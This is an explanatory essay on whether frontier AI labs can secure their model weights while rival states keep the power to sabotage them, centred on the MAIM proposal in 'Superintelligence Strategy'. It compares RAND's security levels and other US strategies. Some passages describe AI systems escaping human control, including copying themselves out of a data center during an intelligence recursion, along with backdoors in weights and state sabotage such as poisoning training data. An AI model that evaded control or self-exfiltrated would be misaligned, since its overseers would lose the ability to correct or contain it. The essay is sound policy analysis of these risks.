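# Can AI labs secure their models while rival states keep the power to sabotage them?

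## Why would one strategy want both secure labs and vulnerable ones?

Writers on national AI strategy commonly ask frontier labs, the companies that build the most capable AI models, to guard their models against theft. Some also want rival states to stay able to disrupt one another's AI projects, so that no state dares to race for dominance. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, March 2025) is the best-known statement of both ideas, and it proposes that governments treat AI much as they have treated nuclear weapons. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a US nonprofit. Eric Schmidt once ran Google, and Alexandr Wang headed the company Scale AI when the paper appeared.

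"Superintelligence Strategy" proposes a three-part plan for managing superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Deterrence is meant to stop any state from seeking sole control of such AI. Nonproliferation, a term from nuclear policy, means keeping dangerous models and the chips that run them away from "rogue actors", the paper's term for terrorist groups and small pariah states. Competitiveness covers most of the rest: military uses of AI, domestic chip factories, laws for AI agents and political stability under automation. The plan calls for secure labs as part of nonproliferation, but deterrence requires that rival states still be able to sabotage them.

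### What a thief gets

A trained AI model consists of numbers, called model weights, that determine what it can do. Training adjusts them over months and at great expense. The weights are stored in a file, usually in a data center, though according to a speaker in *Security*, a talk on the site of the research organisation FAR.AI, some researchers have also kept copies on their laptops. The file for a 2024 frontier model takes up terabytes, but anyone who reaches it can copy it.

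The standard study of how to protect that file is *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Sella Nevo and colleagues for RAND, a US policy research organisation. It concentrates on weights because so much of a lab's spending goes into producing them. Training reportedly cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a finished model cost, by the study's estimate, less than half a cent per thousand tokens, the word fragments in which a language model reads and writes. A thief avoids the training cost and pays only to run the model. Besides the weights, the thief needs only chips and the model's architecture, the structure into which the weights fit. RAND considers the architecture harder to protect than the weights and possible to infer from them. Whoever holds the weights can also remove the safeguards that make a model refuse dangerous requests.

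Nobody can take back a stolen copy of a model, and that copy can be copied again. SecurityWeek, a trade publication, points out that the owner may never learn of the theft, because the original stays where it was. Hendrycks and colleagues compare a public leak to publishing a bioweapon "cookbook", which anyone can go on using indefinitely. Leaks have already happened on a small scale. RAND counted at least one irreversible leak, and arguably two, of models that were among the most capable of their time, citing press reports about a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in early 2024.

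Still, stealing a model's weights does not give the thief everything the lab has. The thief can run one copy for a few users on modest hardware but needs a data center full of advanced chips to run thousands. They also don't get the lab's staff or most of what the staff know. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) deals with this second kind of secret, the techniques and design know-how that improve AI systems. This knowledge is spread across code, documents, experiments and people's heads rather than stored in a single file, although some of it can leak through a brief conversation or a glance at a screen. Without it, the thief is left with the stolen version while the lab trains the next one.

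How much this matters depends on who steals the model. A terrorist group that wants help with one pathogen needs to succeed only once, while a rival state that wants to keep up with the lab has to steal each new model or learn to build its own.

### Five levels of security

How well a lab should protect its weights depends on who might try to steal them. RAND researchers interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and listed 38 ways to steal weights, from unpatched software and guessed passwords to bribery, extortion and armed break-ins. They sorted attackers into five classes by skill and resources, estimated which attacks each class could carry out, and defined a matching security level for each, from SL1 to SL5. The levels are cumulative, so a lab at SL4 also has all the protections of SL1 to SL3.

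| Level | Attackers it is meant to stop | Some of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and skilled hackers who attack at random | Multifactor authentication, screen locks, basic staff training |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts of moderate effort | Storage of weights on servers only, logs of all sensitive access |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, well-resourced terrorist organisations, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Tight limits on who can touch the weights, an insider threat program, two independent layers of security |
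| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking groups and intelligence agencies, of a kind the top states can run over 100 times a year | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, four independent layers |
| SL5 | The handful of operations to which the most capable states give top priority | A completely isolated network for weights outside production use, eight independent layers |

RAND puts terrorists and insiders at the same security level, two below the top, because it judged that defending against either takes a comparable investment. The security target in *Superintelligence Strategy* is defence against well-resourced terrorists and ideological insiders, which is about SL3. Superpower-proof security, which would hold against a top-priority operation by the most capable states, is roughly SL5.

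RAND's scale is a much firmer guide to stopping criminals than to stopping superpowers. RAND says that systems at the first four levels "can likely thwart" their attackers, but only that an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed" to do so. In 2024 it judged SL5 out of reach because some of the necessary equipment did not yet exist and labs would probably need help from the national security community. Engineers were still specifying the level in May 2026, when the first revision of the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* appeared. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed more about the higher levels. Some thought that the SL3 measures would already hold off every attacker, while others thought that no system could ever seriously hinder a top-priority state operation.

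The scale also covers only theft. Information security has three aims, which the US standards agency NIST defines in its *information security* glossary entry, using definitions from US law. Confidentiality means that only authorised people see the information. Integrity means that nobody improperly alters or destroys it. Availability means that those who need the information can get and use it reliably and on time. Copying the weights breaches confidentiality but leaves the lab's project running. Corrupting them attacks integrity, and knocking out a data center's cooling attacks availability. RAND left integrity and availability outside the scope of its study. Sabotage is mostly an attack on those two, though a saboteur who works from inside must first get past many of the same guards, access controls and monitors as a thief.

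### Denial and punishment

Deterrence means keeping someone from doing something they might otherwise choose to do. *What Deters and Why*, a 2018 RAND study on how to prevent wars between states, distinguishes two kinds. Deterrence by denial makes the act unlikely to succeed, as a bank vault does with theft. Deterrence by punishment leaves the act possible but threatens severe consequences afterwards, such as a prison sentence. According to an essay in War on the Rocks, a website on defence and strategy, punishment makes aggression more harmful to the attacker, while denial reduces its benefit.

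Nuclear deterrence between the superpowers rested mainly on punishment. Under mutual assured destruction (MAD), neither side could stop the other's missiles, but each could destroy the other in return. Hendrycks and colleagues modelled their proposal on MAD and named it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Under MAIM, any state that bids for AI dominance can expect rivals to sabotage the attempt. But this is closer to deterrence by denial, because the rival wrecks the project before it succeeds and the state gains nothing from racing. Punishment has a smaller role, since Hendrycks and colleagues allow that states might also threaten targets unconnected with AI.

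Weight security and sabotage are both forms of denial, because both work by making an effort fail. The strategy relies on weight security to defeat thieves who break into the lab, and on sabotage to stop the lab's own project.

### The argument for MAIM

The case for MAIM starts from the possibility of what Hendrycks and colleagues call an intelligence recursion, meaning fully autonomous AI research in which AI systems design the next generation without human researchers. They imagine one AI that does world-class research at 100 times human speed, and then 10,000 copies of it, which on paper would equal the labour of a million scientists. They assume the actual gain would be far smaller, but point out that even a tenfold speedup would fit a decade of AI progress into a year. The tenfold figure is an illustration with no estimate behind it, but the argument depends only on one side's lead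 growing faster than rivals can close it.

A state that runs such a recursion and keeps control of the result might hold what the paper calls a strategic monopoly, so much more power than other states that they survive at its discretion. In the paper's military examples, AI might find submarines hidden in the oceans, locate every mobile missile launcher, or run a missile defence good enough to stop retaliation. Any of these would weaken the nuclear deterrent on which rivals depend, and a state with sole possession of superintelligence might get several at once.

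Suppose instead that the state loses control. Hendrycks and colleagues think this is the more likely result. They call loss of control "highly likely and the default" if people start a full-speed recursion with today's best safeguards. They reason that safeguards on existing models work only some of the time, and that nobody can rehearse the later stages of a recursion without risking loss of control. This is their judgement; they have not measured the risk. An AI system that no one controls would endanger every country, including the one that built it.

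The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #49* argues that a state that builds superintelligence will either keep control of it or lose control, and that its rivals are in danger either way. Much of the argument's force comes from this dilemma, because a government in Beijing or Washington can decide that the other side's project is a threat without first settling whether superintelligence is controllable. The newsletter's chart of possibilities also includes a milder outcome, in which a state controls its recursion and gets neither superintelligence nor a decisive weapon. Even then, the newsletter predicts that the rival will treat the attempt as a severe escalation, since the rival has to judge the project before anyone knows how it will turn out.

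Would a threatened state really attack? The paper notes that Bertrand Russell, ordinarily a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear program in the early 1960s. Neither attack took place, so these cases are better evidence that people consider preventive war than that they wage it. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear facilities, is a closer precedent because someone carried out the sabotage, and did so without open war.

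The next premise is that AI projects are easy to disrupt. A rival could use methods ranging from espionage and quiet tampering to open cyberattacks and missiles. Hendrycks and colleagues claim that at most companies, a spy needs only one previously unknown flaw in Slack or the iPhone to watch an AI project from within. Training runs also behave unpredictably without any interference, so the effects of sabotage may look like bad luck. A government could try to protect its project by burying the data center. Hendrycks and colleagues reply that construction would then take three to five times as long and push the total cost into the several hundreds of billions of dollars, and that insiders and hackers would still be a danger. They cite no source for those figures, but their broader point does not depend on them, since a rival could also sabotage the site during the years of construction.

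On these premises, a government that understands its position holds back because it expects rivals to cripple its bid for dominance before it succeeds. One rival that finds the risk unacceptable is enough to deter it. *Superintelligence Strategy* argues that no treaty is necessary as long as states collectively recognise the situation, and that MAIM already describes the relationship between the AI superpowers.

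That last step depends on what the leaders involved believe. *What Deters and Why* stresses that a deterrent works only through the perceptions of the state it is meant to restrain, and finds that deterrence fails as often through paranoia and desperation as through opportunism. Leaders have little reason to stop if they doubt that a rival can sabotage their project, and they may decide that racing is less dangerous if they believe a rival is about to finish first.

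Hendrycks and colleagues accept that MAIM has to be maintained, and their model for doing so comes from the Cold War. In the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their defences against each other's missiles, because a side that felt safe from retaliation might be tempted to strike. In this part of their strategy, they similarly favour understandings between states not to fortify their largest data centers, so that those centers stay exposed to attack.

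The nonproliferation part of the strategy calls for labs to screen their staff, restrict access to the weights and keep intruders out. But if nobody could break into a lab, rival states couldn't sabotage it from within. An employee who might smuggle a model to terrorists has the same access as one who might corrupt a training run for a foreign intelligence service, and hackers can exploit the same software flaw for either purpose.

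## What does "Superintelligence Strategy" ask labs to secure, and against whom?

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks and colleagues want labs to keep out well-resourced terrorist organisations and to stop employees who would leak a model out of conviction. They advise against trying to keep out the most capable states. If labs could secure their models to exactly that level, the strategy would be consistent, because terrorists would fail and foreign intelligence services would still get in. But some of the paper's security advice makes sense mainly against a state, and a close contributor to the paper has since listed heavily secured projects among the things that could undermine MAIM.

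### What labs should protect

The security advice is based on a difference between superpowers and terrorists. Threats can restrain a superpower because it has AI projects and much else that it doesn't want to lose. Terrorists are harder to predict, so Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that states have to limit what terrorists can do. Those limits also help deterrence, since the paper argues that MAIM, like nuclear deterrence, requires dangerous capabilities to stay with rational actors. So far, this security doesn't conflict with leaving labs vulnerable to sabotage by rival states, because it is aimed at people whom a threat of sabotage wouldn't deter.

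"Superintelligence Strategy" asks labs to guard their model weights and the research ideas behind them. Some of the proposed measures are ordinary, such as closing the blinds during internal presentations. Others are more demanding, such as building several layers of defence so that one failure does not expose the weights, limiting access to staff who need it, and running programs to spot insiders who might turn against their employer. A more unusual suggestion is for companies to announce, truthfully or as a bluff, that their weights contain hidden backdoors, or secret weaknesses, that could expose a thief to attack if it used the stolen model.

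"Superintelligence Strategy" also asks governments to change the anti-discrimination rules that, by its account, prevent rigorous background checks. Governments would require labs to undergo penetration tests, in which friendly hackers try to break in and report what they find. Security agencies would tell labs what they know about adversaries' hacking methods, and labs would hear about employees whom other labs had dismissed as serious security risks. The paper also proposes an international ban on releasing the weights of any model that matches an expert virologist.

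That ban reflects their greatest worry, the public release of a model that can help build weapons of mass destruction. They call theft by a rival superpower "concerning" but think public release may be far worse, because anyone could then use the model, including terrorists, who are much more likely than states to make bioweapons. This is why they rank an idealistic employee beside a terrorist group as a threat. Some people in AI believe that everyone should have access to the technology, or that AI systems themselves should be free. The paper quotes Rich Sutton, who co-wrote a standard AI textbook, as saying that people should not resist succession by AI. While a spy who stole the weights would have good reason to keep them secret, an employee with such views might publish them.

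### Why not keep out superpowers too?

Hendrycks and colleagues call security against superpowers implausible and give three reasons for not attempting it. First, they write that closing every avenue of espionage could take years of extreme focus, citing the RAND study that judged SL5 out of reach in 2024. Second, they say labs would lose talent, because Chinese nationals make up a double-digit percentage of the researchers at most US AI companies and many other researchers would struggle to get a security clearance. Removing the Chinese researchers would drive them abroad, and the company would have to move its remaining staff to an isolated site. Third, they argue that such measures would raise the risk of escalation under MAIM.

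The amount of time and talent a lab would lose by tightening security can change. The paper gives no source for the share of Chinese nationals, although its argument needs only that the share be large. A bigger problem is that losing researchers hurts a lab only while people do the research. Rivals have the most reason to sabotage an intelligence recursion, which doesn't need human researchers. A government about to start one would lose much less by sending foreign staff away than a lab would today. So the talent argument is weakest for the projects that rivals would fear most, and Hendrycks and colleagues do not address this.

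"Superintelligence Strategy" calls the measures both ineffective and escalatory. They could alarm a rival even if they didn't keep it out, because the rival couldn't be sure that they had failed, and it could see a lab dismissing its foreign staff and moving everyone else to a remote compound. That would look like preparation for a bid for dominance. It would also closely resemble the government-run "Manhattan Project" for AI that Hendrycks and colleagues reject earlier in the paper, a desert compound that satellites could easily observe.

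This last reason would still apply even if security that could keep out a superpower became cheap. It implies that leaving a lab open to foreign spies has some value. It also makes the security advice depend on MAIM, not only on the threat from terrorists.

### The middle option

Near the end of the paper, Hendrycks and colleagues compare low, medium and high levels of control over AI on several questions. They recommend the medium level every time. Three of the rows bear on lab security:

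| | Low control | Medium control (recommended) | High control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Managing risk | No restrictions | MAIM, nonproliferation and competitiveness | A pause in AI development |
| Which states hold weights that could be used as weapons | All, including rogue states | Several responsible states | One state with a strategic monopoly |
| Information security | Ordinary company practice | Enough to stop terrorists with ample funds | Superpower-proof, even against top-priority state operations |

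The table puts superpower-proof security in the same column as a strategic monopoly, and a state that wanted to be the only one with powerful AI would need that security. In the recommended column, several states hold powerful models, so if a rival superpower steals one, more than one responsible state still has the technology. Hendrycks and colleagues also say elsewhere that superpowers should give up trying to be the only state with capable AI and compete over chip factories and drones.

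But the recommended column keeps the weights away from rogue states, while its security standard covers only terrorist groups. The paper's example of a rogue state is North Korea, which it says has taken billions through hacking and cryptocurrency theft. A government with that record is a stronger attacker than most terrorist groups, so a lab that met only the recommended standard might still lose its model to a rogue state. Keeping North Korea out probably takes more security than keeping terrorists out, and the additional measures would also hinder Chinese or American hackers.

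Stolen copies raise a similar problem, because once a superpower has taken a model, terrorists can try to steal it from the superpower instead of from the lab. The lab's defences can't protect that copy, so nonproliferation needs every state that steals a model to guard it at least as well as the lab did. Hendrycks and colleagues hope that great powers will see a common interest in this, as they did with nuclear material, but their standard for labs does nothing to bring it about.

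The table also goes from terrorists to top-priority state operations, skipping RAND's SL4, which covers routine state hacking. "Superintelligence Strategy" doesn't say whether labs should reach SL4, and Hendrycks has elsewhere given the target only as "SL3 or SL4".

The choice between SL3 and SL4 matters a great deal to MAIM. If a lab stops at SL3, a rival can expect its ordinary spying to keep working. At SL4 ordinary spying should fail, and the rival would have to use one of its few top-priority operations to get inside. Such an operation might cripple a project the rival already knew to be dangerous, but it would be much less useful for watching a dozen projects to find out which was dangerous. Either level could count as the middle option if a lab can build a defence that reaches that level and no higher.

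### Keeping projects exposed

"Superintelligence Strategy" asks states, in its chapter on deterrence, to get better at attacking AI projects. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to have more cyberattack options so that they need not resort to missiles. States could find out what a lab's scientists are working on. They could also poison training data, corrupt the weights, interfere with the software that copes with faulty chips, or undermine a data center's power and cooling. Some of these attacks would leave few signs, and Hendrycks and colleagues see this as an advantage because such attacks would do little diplomatic damage.

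The introduction to "Superintelligence Strategy" lists examples of the technical work each part of the strategy requires. For deterrence, the example is preparing cyberattacks on AI data centers, and for information security, it is patching known vulnerabilities in AI developers' computers. The list doesn't explain how one task affects the other.

Read literally, "Superintelligence Strategy" allows lab security and the threat of sabotage to coexist. The cyberattacks it envisions rely on zero-days, flaws that a program's maker doesn't know about and so hasn't fixed. A lab could patch every known vulnerability and still be open to an intelligence service with a stock of unknown ones. An appendix proposes measuring the strength of MAIM by the number of critical zero-days that could maim a major AI project, but it offers no measure of information security. A government guided by these metrics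 would count new ways into AI labs as progress and would have no figure for how well its own labs were protected.

But the rest of the security advice also covers unknown flaws. Penetration testers look for weaknesses that nobody has noticed yet, and layers of defence reduce what an attacker gains from any single flaw. Governments would also face a choice that the paper doesn't discuss. If a US agency found a zero-day in the iPhone, one of the two products that "Superintelligence Strategy" names as a way into most AI companies, the agency could keep the flaw for use against Chinese labs. That would add to the arsenal that the deterrence chapter calls for. Or the agency could tell Apple and so protect American labs, which is the kind of help they would want from their government.

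The advice not to fortify concerns only the hardening of massive data centers, and it follows a discussion of hypersonic missiles and underground construction. "Superintelligence Strategy" warns that even rumours of such hardening could make rivals fear that a state was about to gamble with everyone's security. The passage doesn't mention passwords, staff vetting or access to weights. A state could keep a promise to leave its data centers above ground and still guard its models closely.

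Hendrycks and colleagues apply the promise only to buildings, but their reason for it also applies to computer security. As with the old limits on missile defence, the worry is that a state will take more risks once it feels safe, and having computers that no foreign hacker can enter could make it feel somewhat safer.

"Superintelligence Strategy" includes an example of an escalation ladder that classes the theft of model weights as covert sabotage, on the same rung as attacks that degrade a training run. A lab that protects its weights from a rival state is therefore blocking one of the actions through which MAIM is supposed to work.

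### Description or recommendation?

How serious this is depends on whether MAIM is a prediction that states will sabotage each other's AI projects or a recommendation that they should. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, complain that they can't tell which it is. They examine only the prediction, and doubt it. They argue that nuclear deterrence depended on unmistakable attacks and near-certain retaliation, whereas AI development has no obvious red line and a maiming attack might not work.

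"Superintelligence Strategy" shifts between describing MAIM and recommending ways to maintain it. In the abstract, Hendrycks and colleagues say that MAIM "already describes" the position of the AI superpowers. In the appendix, they call it a dynamic that "may soon exist" and deny that they are advocating attacks on other countries' AI facilities. They compare themselves to Cold War analysts who described mutual assured destruction without wanting a nuclear war. But in the deterrence chapter they go well beyond description. They say states should not leave MAIM to chance, and their proposals for more cyberattacks and against fortification are ways of maintaining it.

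The wording on sabotage in "Superintelligence Strategy" changed between the first version, of March 2025, and the version of April 2025. In the March executive summary, states "may preventively sabotage competing AI projects". In the April summary, they threaten to sabotage only "destabilizing" projects, as a deterrent. The April abstract still describes rivals responding to a bid for dominance with "preventive sabotage". The summary's sentence on protecting model weights from rogue actors did not change. The milder wording makes little practical difference to a lab's security team, because a threat of sabotage is believable only if the rival could carry it out, which requires the same access as sabotage itself.

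Adam Khoja, whom Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang thank for close involvement in the paper, gives the clearest statement of the recommendation in a comment under Wildeford and Delaney's article. He concedes that the paper could have better separated its descriptive claim from its normative one. As he puts it, the descriptive claim is that states can watch and cripple any rival AI project that depends on a huge concentration of computing power, and have reason to do so if the rival is pulling far ahead or seems likely to lose control. The normative claim is that states should work to preserve this mutual vulnerability as the technology changes.

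Khoja names three changes that could erode states' power to sabotage each other's AI projects. AI development might come to need less centralised computing, states might harden their infrastructure, and tighter security might make it harder for rivals to observe projects or steal their weights. To prevent this, states could keep their computing power in a few places, be open about what it is doing, and limit how they harden it. A state could impose some of these conditions by itself, for instance by threatening to sabotage any project that starts building a large underground data center. Others would need both sides to agree.

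This goes further than the paper, whose passage on fortification covers buildings. Khoja applies the same reasoning to information security, and explains why theft might count as sabotage even though the victim's project keeps running. The danger to a state comes from the gap between its own AI and its rival's, and copying the leader's weights narrows that gap, so Khoja calls stealing weights "arguably a type of maiming attack".

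Khoja accepts that limited visibility and unreliable attacks make MAIM less stable than nuclear deterrence, but says they don't seem to be problems "in the current regime of terrible security and few frontier datacenters". On this view, bad security at AI labs is part of what makes MAIM workable today, yet the nonproliferation chapter asks labs to fix it. Khoja was giving a personal view in a comment, which doesn't bind Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang. But the view follows naturally from their argument, and it is hard to see how they could reject it without giving up the idea that MAIM needs maintenance.

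Wildeford and Delaney sketch the opposite policy, in which the United States hardens its AI projects, hides their progress, and promises massive retaliation for any attack. They call this risky, but not obviously riskier than accepting MAIM without firm agreement on red lines. They also support the nonproliferation measures in "Superintelligence Strategy". A lab following this policy would have no reason to stop at security that keeps out terrorists, since every improvement also helps against rival states. Only those who accept the paper's recommendation to keep projects vulnerable have to work out how to keep terrorists out while leaving states able to sabotage them.

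The descriptive claim that AI projects are easy to sabotage is consistent with advising labs to make theirs harder to sabotage. If labs follow that advice, the claim may become less accurate, but only in part, because access controls don't stop a missile. The recommendation, however, conflicts with the security advice wherever a measure against terrorists also keeps out a superpower, since both apply to the same computers and staff. The middle option is meant to avoid that conflict.

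### Advice that fits a state better than a terrorist

Several passages on security do not fit the middle option. "Superintelligence Strategy" gives one concrete example of pressure on an insider, in which a researcher at a US company visits an "adversarial country" and officials demand confidential research ideas before letting the researcher leave. The example appears in a discussion of how to secure weights from rogue actors, but these officials work for a government, and the description fits China at least as well as any pariah state. The obvious remedies would be to restrict travel or to stop employing people with family in such countries. Those come close to the measures that the paper rejects a few paragraphs later because American labs would lose their talent.

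"Superintelligence Strategy" also asks labs to protect their research ideas, which raises a similar doubt. A terrorist group can do a great deal of harm with a finished model, but it has much less use for a better training method because it lacks the data center to apply it. Other labs and the states behind them gain the most from a lab's research ideas, although a technique that made training much cheaper could eventually help a small group. Still, a lab that guards its ideas as carefully as its weights is mostly defending itself against competitors and superpowers.

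Government help with hacking threats can also help labs defend against foreign states, although Hendrycks and colleagues describe its purpose as countering terrorist cyberattacks. Intelligence agencies' main advantage over companies is likely to be their knowledge of how foreign intelligence services operate. An agency could try to share only what it knows about terrorists, but that would give labs rather little. If it shares the rest, labs learn to recognise the attackers that MAIM relies on.

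The sharpest conflict comes from the paper's precautions against AI systems escaping human control, rather than from its advice on theft. Hendrycks and colleagues say that anyone who runs an intelligence recursion should cut the data center's outside connections, so that an AI cannot copy itself elsewhere. Other AI systems should scan code and data for backdoors and suspicious instructions. These sensible precautions would also obstruct a foreign saboteur. A hacker cannot easily reach a disconnected network, and a scan might find backdoors that a rival had planted. Hendrycks and colleagues thus advise the strictest security for an intelligence recursion, the kind of project that they most want rivals to be able to stop.

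Hendrycks and colleagues might answer that nobody should be running such a project yet, since they call one "currently ill-advised". They look forward only to a slow recursion under multilateral supervision, when relations between the great powers are better. Rivals who help supervise a project have less need to break into it. But if a state started a recursion alone and ran it carefully, its precautions would make an accident less likely while also making the project harder for anyone else to stop.

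## How do other AI strategies treat security and sabotage?

Hendrycks and colleagues are unusual in advising labs not to pursue the strongest security. Most other American proposals on AI and national security would have labs keep out the Chinese state as well as terrorists. These proposals differ more on sabotage. Some don't discuss attacks on Chinese AI projects, while one influential report recommends that the United States begin them early.

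The oldest of these proposals is *Situational Awareness*, a book-length essay that Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published in June 2024. Its chapter on security is *Lock Down the Labs*. *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025), a report that the company Gladstone AI released in April 2025, considers how the US government could back an effort to build superintelligence. That July, the White House published *Winning the Race* (2025), better known as the AI Action Plan. *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, describes the aims of the SL5 Task Force, a group of engineers and security specialists who want US labs to be able to reach RAND's top security level.

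The table compares these proposals with "Superintelligence Strategy" and with the alternative to MAIM that Wildeford and Delaney sketch.

| Proposal | How secure, and against whom | Attacks on rivals' AI projects | The rival's defences |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Superintelligence Strategy" | Enough to stop well-funded terrorists and insiders | Every great power should be able to carry them out | Should stay weak enough for sabotage to work |
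| Aschenbrenner | Enough to stop China's best spies | None proposed in the security chapter | Not discussed there |
| Harris and Harris | SL5 for superintelligence, plus protection from physical attack | The US should disrupt China's projects from the start | Assumed weak enough to disrupt |
| The White House | Protection from hackers and insiders, with no level set | Not part of the provisions on company security | Not part of those provisions |
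| SL5 Task Force | SL5, available within months of a decision, against the most capable states | None proposed | Not discussed |
| Wildeford and Delaney's alternative | Enough to make sabotage likely to fail | Massive retaliation if attacked | Not discussed |

### Keeping China out

Aschenbrenner wants strong security because theft would erase the American lead. He most fears that, just as the United States is about to start an intelligence recursion, China will steal a model that can automate AI research. China could then start its own recursion, even if it had been far behind, and both countries would rush ahead with no time for safety. He thinks the United States would have a reasonable margin for making superintelligence safe with a lead of one or two years, but none with a lead of one or two months.

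Khoja, who defends MAIM, thinks a theft that narrows the gap makes the weaker state safer, while Aschenbrenner sees the narrow gap as the danger. Nobody has tested either claim, and both could be right at different times. Catching up might reassure China for a while, then frighten both governments once either could start a recursion.

Aschenbrenner also wants labs to start protecting their research ideas years before the weights of a dangerous model exist, because they are inventing the techniques for building it now. He estimates that stealing those techniques could help China as much as a computing cluster ten times larger, or more. He wants data centers to be cut off from outside networks and guarded like military bases. Researchers would work in rooms built for classified material, and the National Security Agency or a similar body would keep trying to break in to test the defenses. He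 thinks this is possible only with government help. He cites an unnamed security expert who estimated that even after a private company's crash security program, China could probably still steal the weights if it made the theft its top priority.

This level of security would slow research. Aschenbrenner argues that the country is better off with labs that work at 90 percent speed and keep their secrets than with faster labs that lose everything to China. But he recognises that an individual lab has the opposite incentive, since a 10 percent slowdown may let its American competitors pass it.

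His account of lab security dates from 2024. Harris and Harris say most US frontier labs have improved somewhat since then, though not enough to stop China. They believe the Chinese Communist Party has almost certainly penetrated all of them. Some cases of Chinese theft are public, such as that of a former Google engineer who passed AI trade secrets to Chinese firms, but the broader claim rests largely on unnamed sources. One, a researcher who spoke to Harris and Harris during an earlier investigation, described a running joke that the researcher's lab was "the leading Chinese AI lab".

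The SL5 Task Force wants labs to have the option of very strong security without paying for all of it now. It began work in March 2025, the month "Superintelligence Strategy" appeared. The Institute for Security and Technology describes its mission as letting US labs reach SL5 in the coming years and activate it "within 3-6 months of choosing to do so". The first draft of the task force's *SL5 Standard for AI Security* sets a six-month limit and a target of 2028 or 2029 for having the option ready. Labs would have to start early on secure buildings and specialised hardware, which take years, but could wait to adopt the rest. The institute warns that on the current path, AI research will probably be automated before any lab reaches SL5.

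The draft standard describes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 people whose expertise is years ahead of anything public. This attacker can work for years, spend up to $1 billion and draw on a state's infrastructure. The task force mainly intends SL5 to protect a lab that is close to fully automating AI research, which is the project Hendrycks and colleagues most want rivals to be able to sabotage.

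In the *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, the task force notes that hostile states have strong incentives to acquire automated AI research "or prevent rivals from doing so". MAIM also predicts that states will try to stop their rivals, but the task force treats this as a threat to defend against. Its goals therefore include integrity and availability as well as confidentiality, and are broader than those of the RAND study that defined SL5. For buildings, labs could still choose narrower requirements aimed only at theft. Security executives from OpenAI and Anthropic contributed to the draft, although the task force cautions that this doesn't mean they endorse all of it.

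US government policy is much less specific. The law firm Steptoe's *National Security and the AI Action Plan* quotes the plan's call for government and industry to protect AI innovations from "malicious cyber actors, insider threats, and others". The plan also calls for high-security data centers for military and intelligence use. Neither provision gives labs a target like SL3 or SL5. The plan opens with a statement by Donald Trump that the United States must achieve "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". This may be only a slogan, but if Beijing took it literally, it would see the kind of bid that MAIM is meant to deter.

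Later US policy has dealt mainly with what AI models do. A June 2, 2026 executive order created a voluntary framework for frontier models and made cybercrime enforcement a priority, according to Greenberg Traurig's *White House Issues Executive Order Targeting Frontier AI Models* (2026). Cameron (2026) reports in *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance* that the order asks companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess a model before release.

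In September 2026, Trump and six technology companies signed a voluntary accord. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes its four layers of oversight: technical controls, an internal team that checks them, an outside auditor and a board committee. These are meant to stop models from hacking other systems or helping with biological and chemical threats. As described, they don't specify which spies or saboteurs companies should keep out. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) adds that a new "Super Intelligence Force" will report within 120 days on AI's risks and opportunities, so a more specific policy may follow.

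Other American writers want the government to address sabotage directly. *AI Integrity* (2026) recommends that NIST and the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation write voluntary standards against tampering, with protections graded up to SL4 and SL5. Christopher Covino, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), considers sabotage, which MAIM depends on, worse than theft. He wrote in response to the Action Plan that it would be a shame for someone to steal America's investment in AI "or worse, sabotage" it.

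Governments also have reasons to prevent sabotage that are unrelated to a race to superintelligence. In *New Counterintelligence Map for the AI Age*, Feith imagines a war in which Chinese-made equipment inside US data centers suddenly shifts their demand for electricity and destabilises the grid across 20 states. A rival could use the same kind of access to stop an AI project, so leaving data centers open to that sabotage may also leave them open to a wider attack.

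### Combining defence with attack

Harris and Harris make the strongest case for combining security with sabotage. They want the United States to delay China's progress toward superintelligence, and to secure its own labs before pushing toward a superintelligence it can control. Without good security, they argue, faster American research would help China at least as much as the United States. They redacted much of their public account of how to delay China, but they clearly mean more than export controls, because they call for "offensive operations" against rival projects.

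They favour attacking early because they think defence alone will fail. The special forces operators and intelligence specialists they consulted insisted that nobody can build a perfect defence. A security team should therefore look for threats outside the project and act against them. The operators also said that a government doesn't know whether it can carry out an attack until it has tried one on an adversary.

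Harris and Harris support their claim about weak defences with a visit to a data center in November 2024. A former special forces operator judged that an attack costing under $20,000 could destroy a key component. The head of security told them that repairs would take at least six months and perhaps a year. The facility cost about $2 billion, and they estimate that protecting it from this attack would cost a few hundred thousand dollars. They want such improvements to force attackers to use methods that the United States can trace, so that it can threaten to retaliate, but they don't expect them to stop every saboteur.

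Harris and Harris also explain how sabotage can lead to theft. Suppose a lab keeps its weights in a data center that no spy can enter, and a rival destroys the building. The lab must then either stop work and let the rival get ahead, or move to a less secure data center where the rival can steal the model. They conclude that a lab in a race can't protect its weights from theft unless it also protects its data center from destruction.

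In a footnote, they credit Hendrycks with an exception to their argument. If the United States and China are only trying to stop each other from reaching superintelligence, a lab that loses its data center can put the weights in safe storage and wait. The exception supports "Superintelligence Strategy" because it shows how a lab could protect its weights and still be open to sabotage. But it applies only when states have stopped racing, which is what MAIM is supposed to achieve. If deterrence fails and the race continues, leaving data centers exposed also makes the weights harder to protect.

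Harris and Harris acknowledge that attacking China's projects could start a wider conflict, but they argue that building superintelligence would probably provoke China anyway. In another footnote, they say mutual sabotage could lead to MAIM, which they describe as a new and potentially unstable equilibrium. Like Hendrycks and colleagues, they expect sabotage, but they want the United States to come out of it with a large lead.

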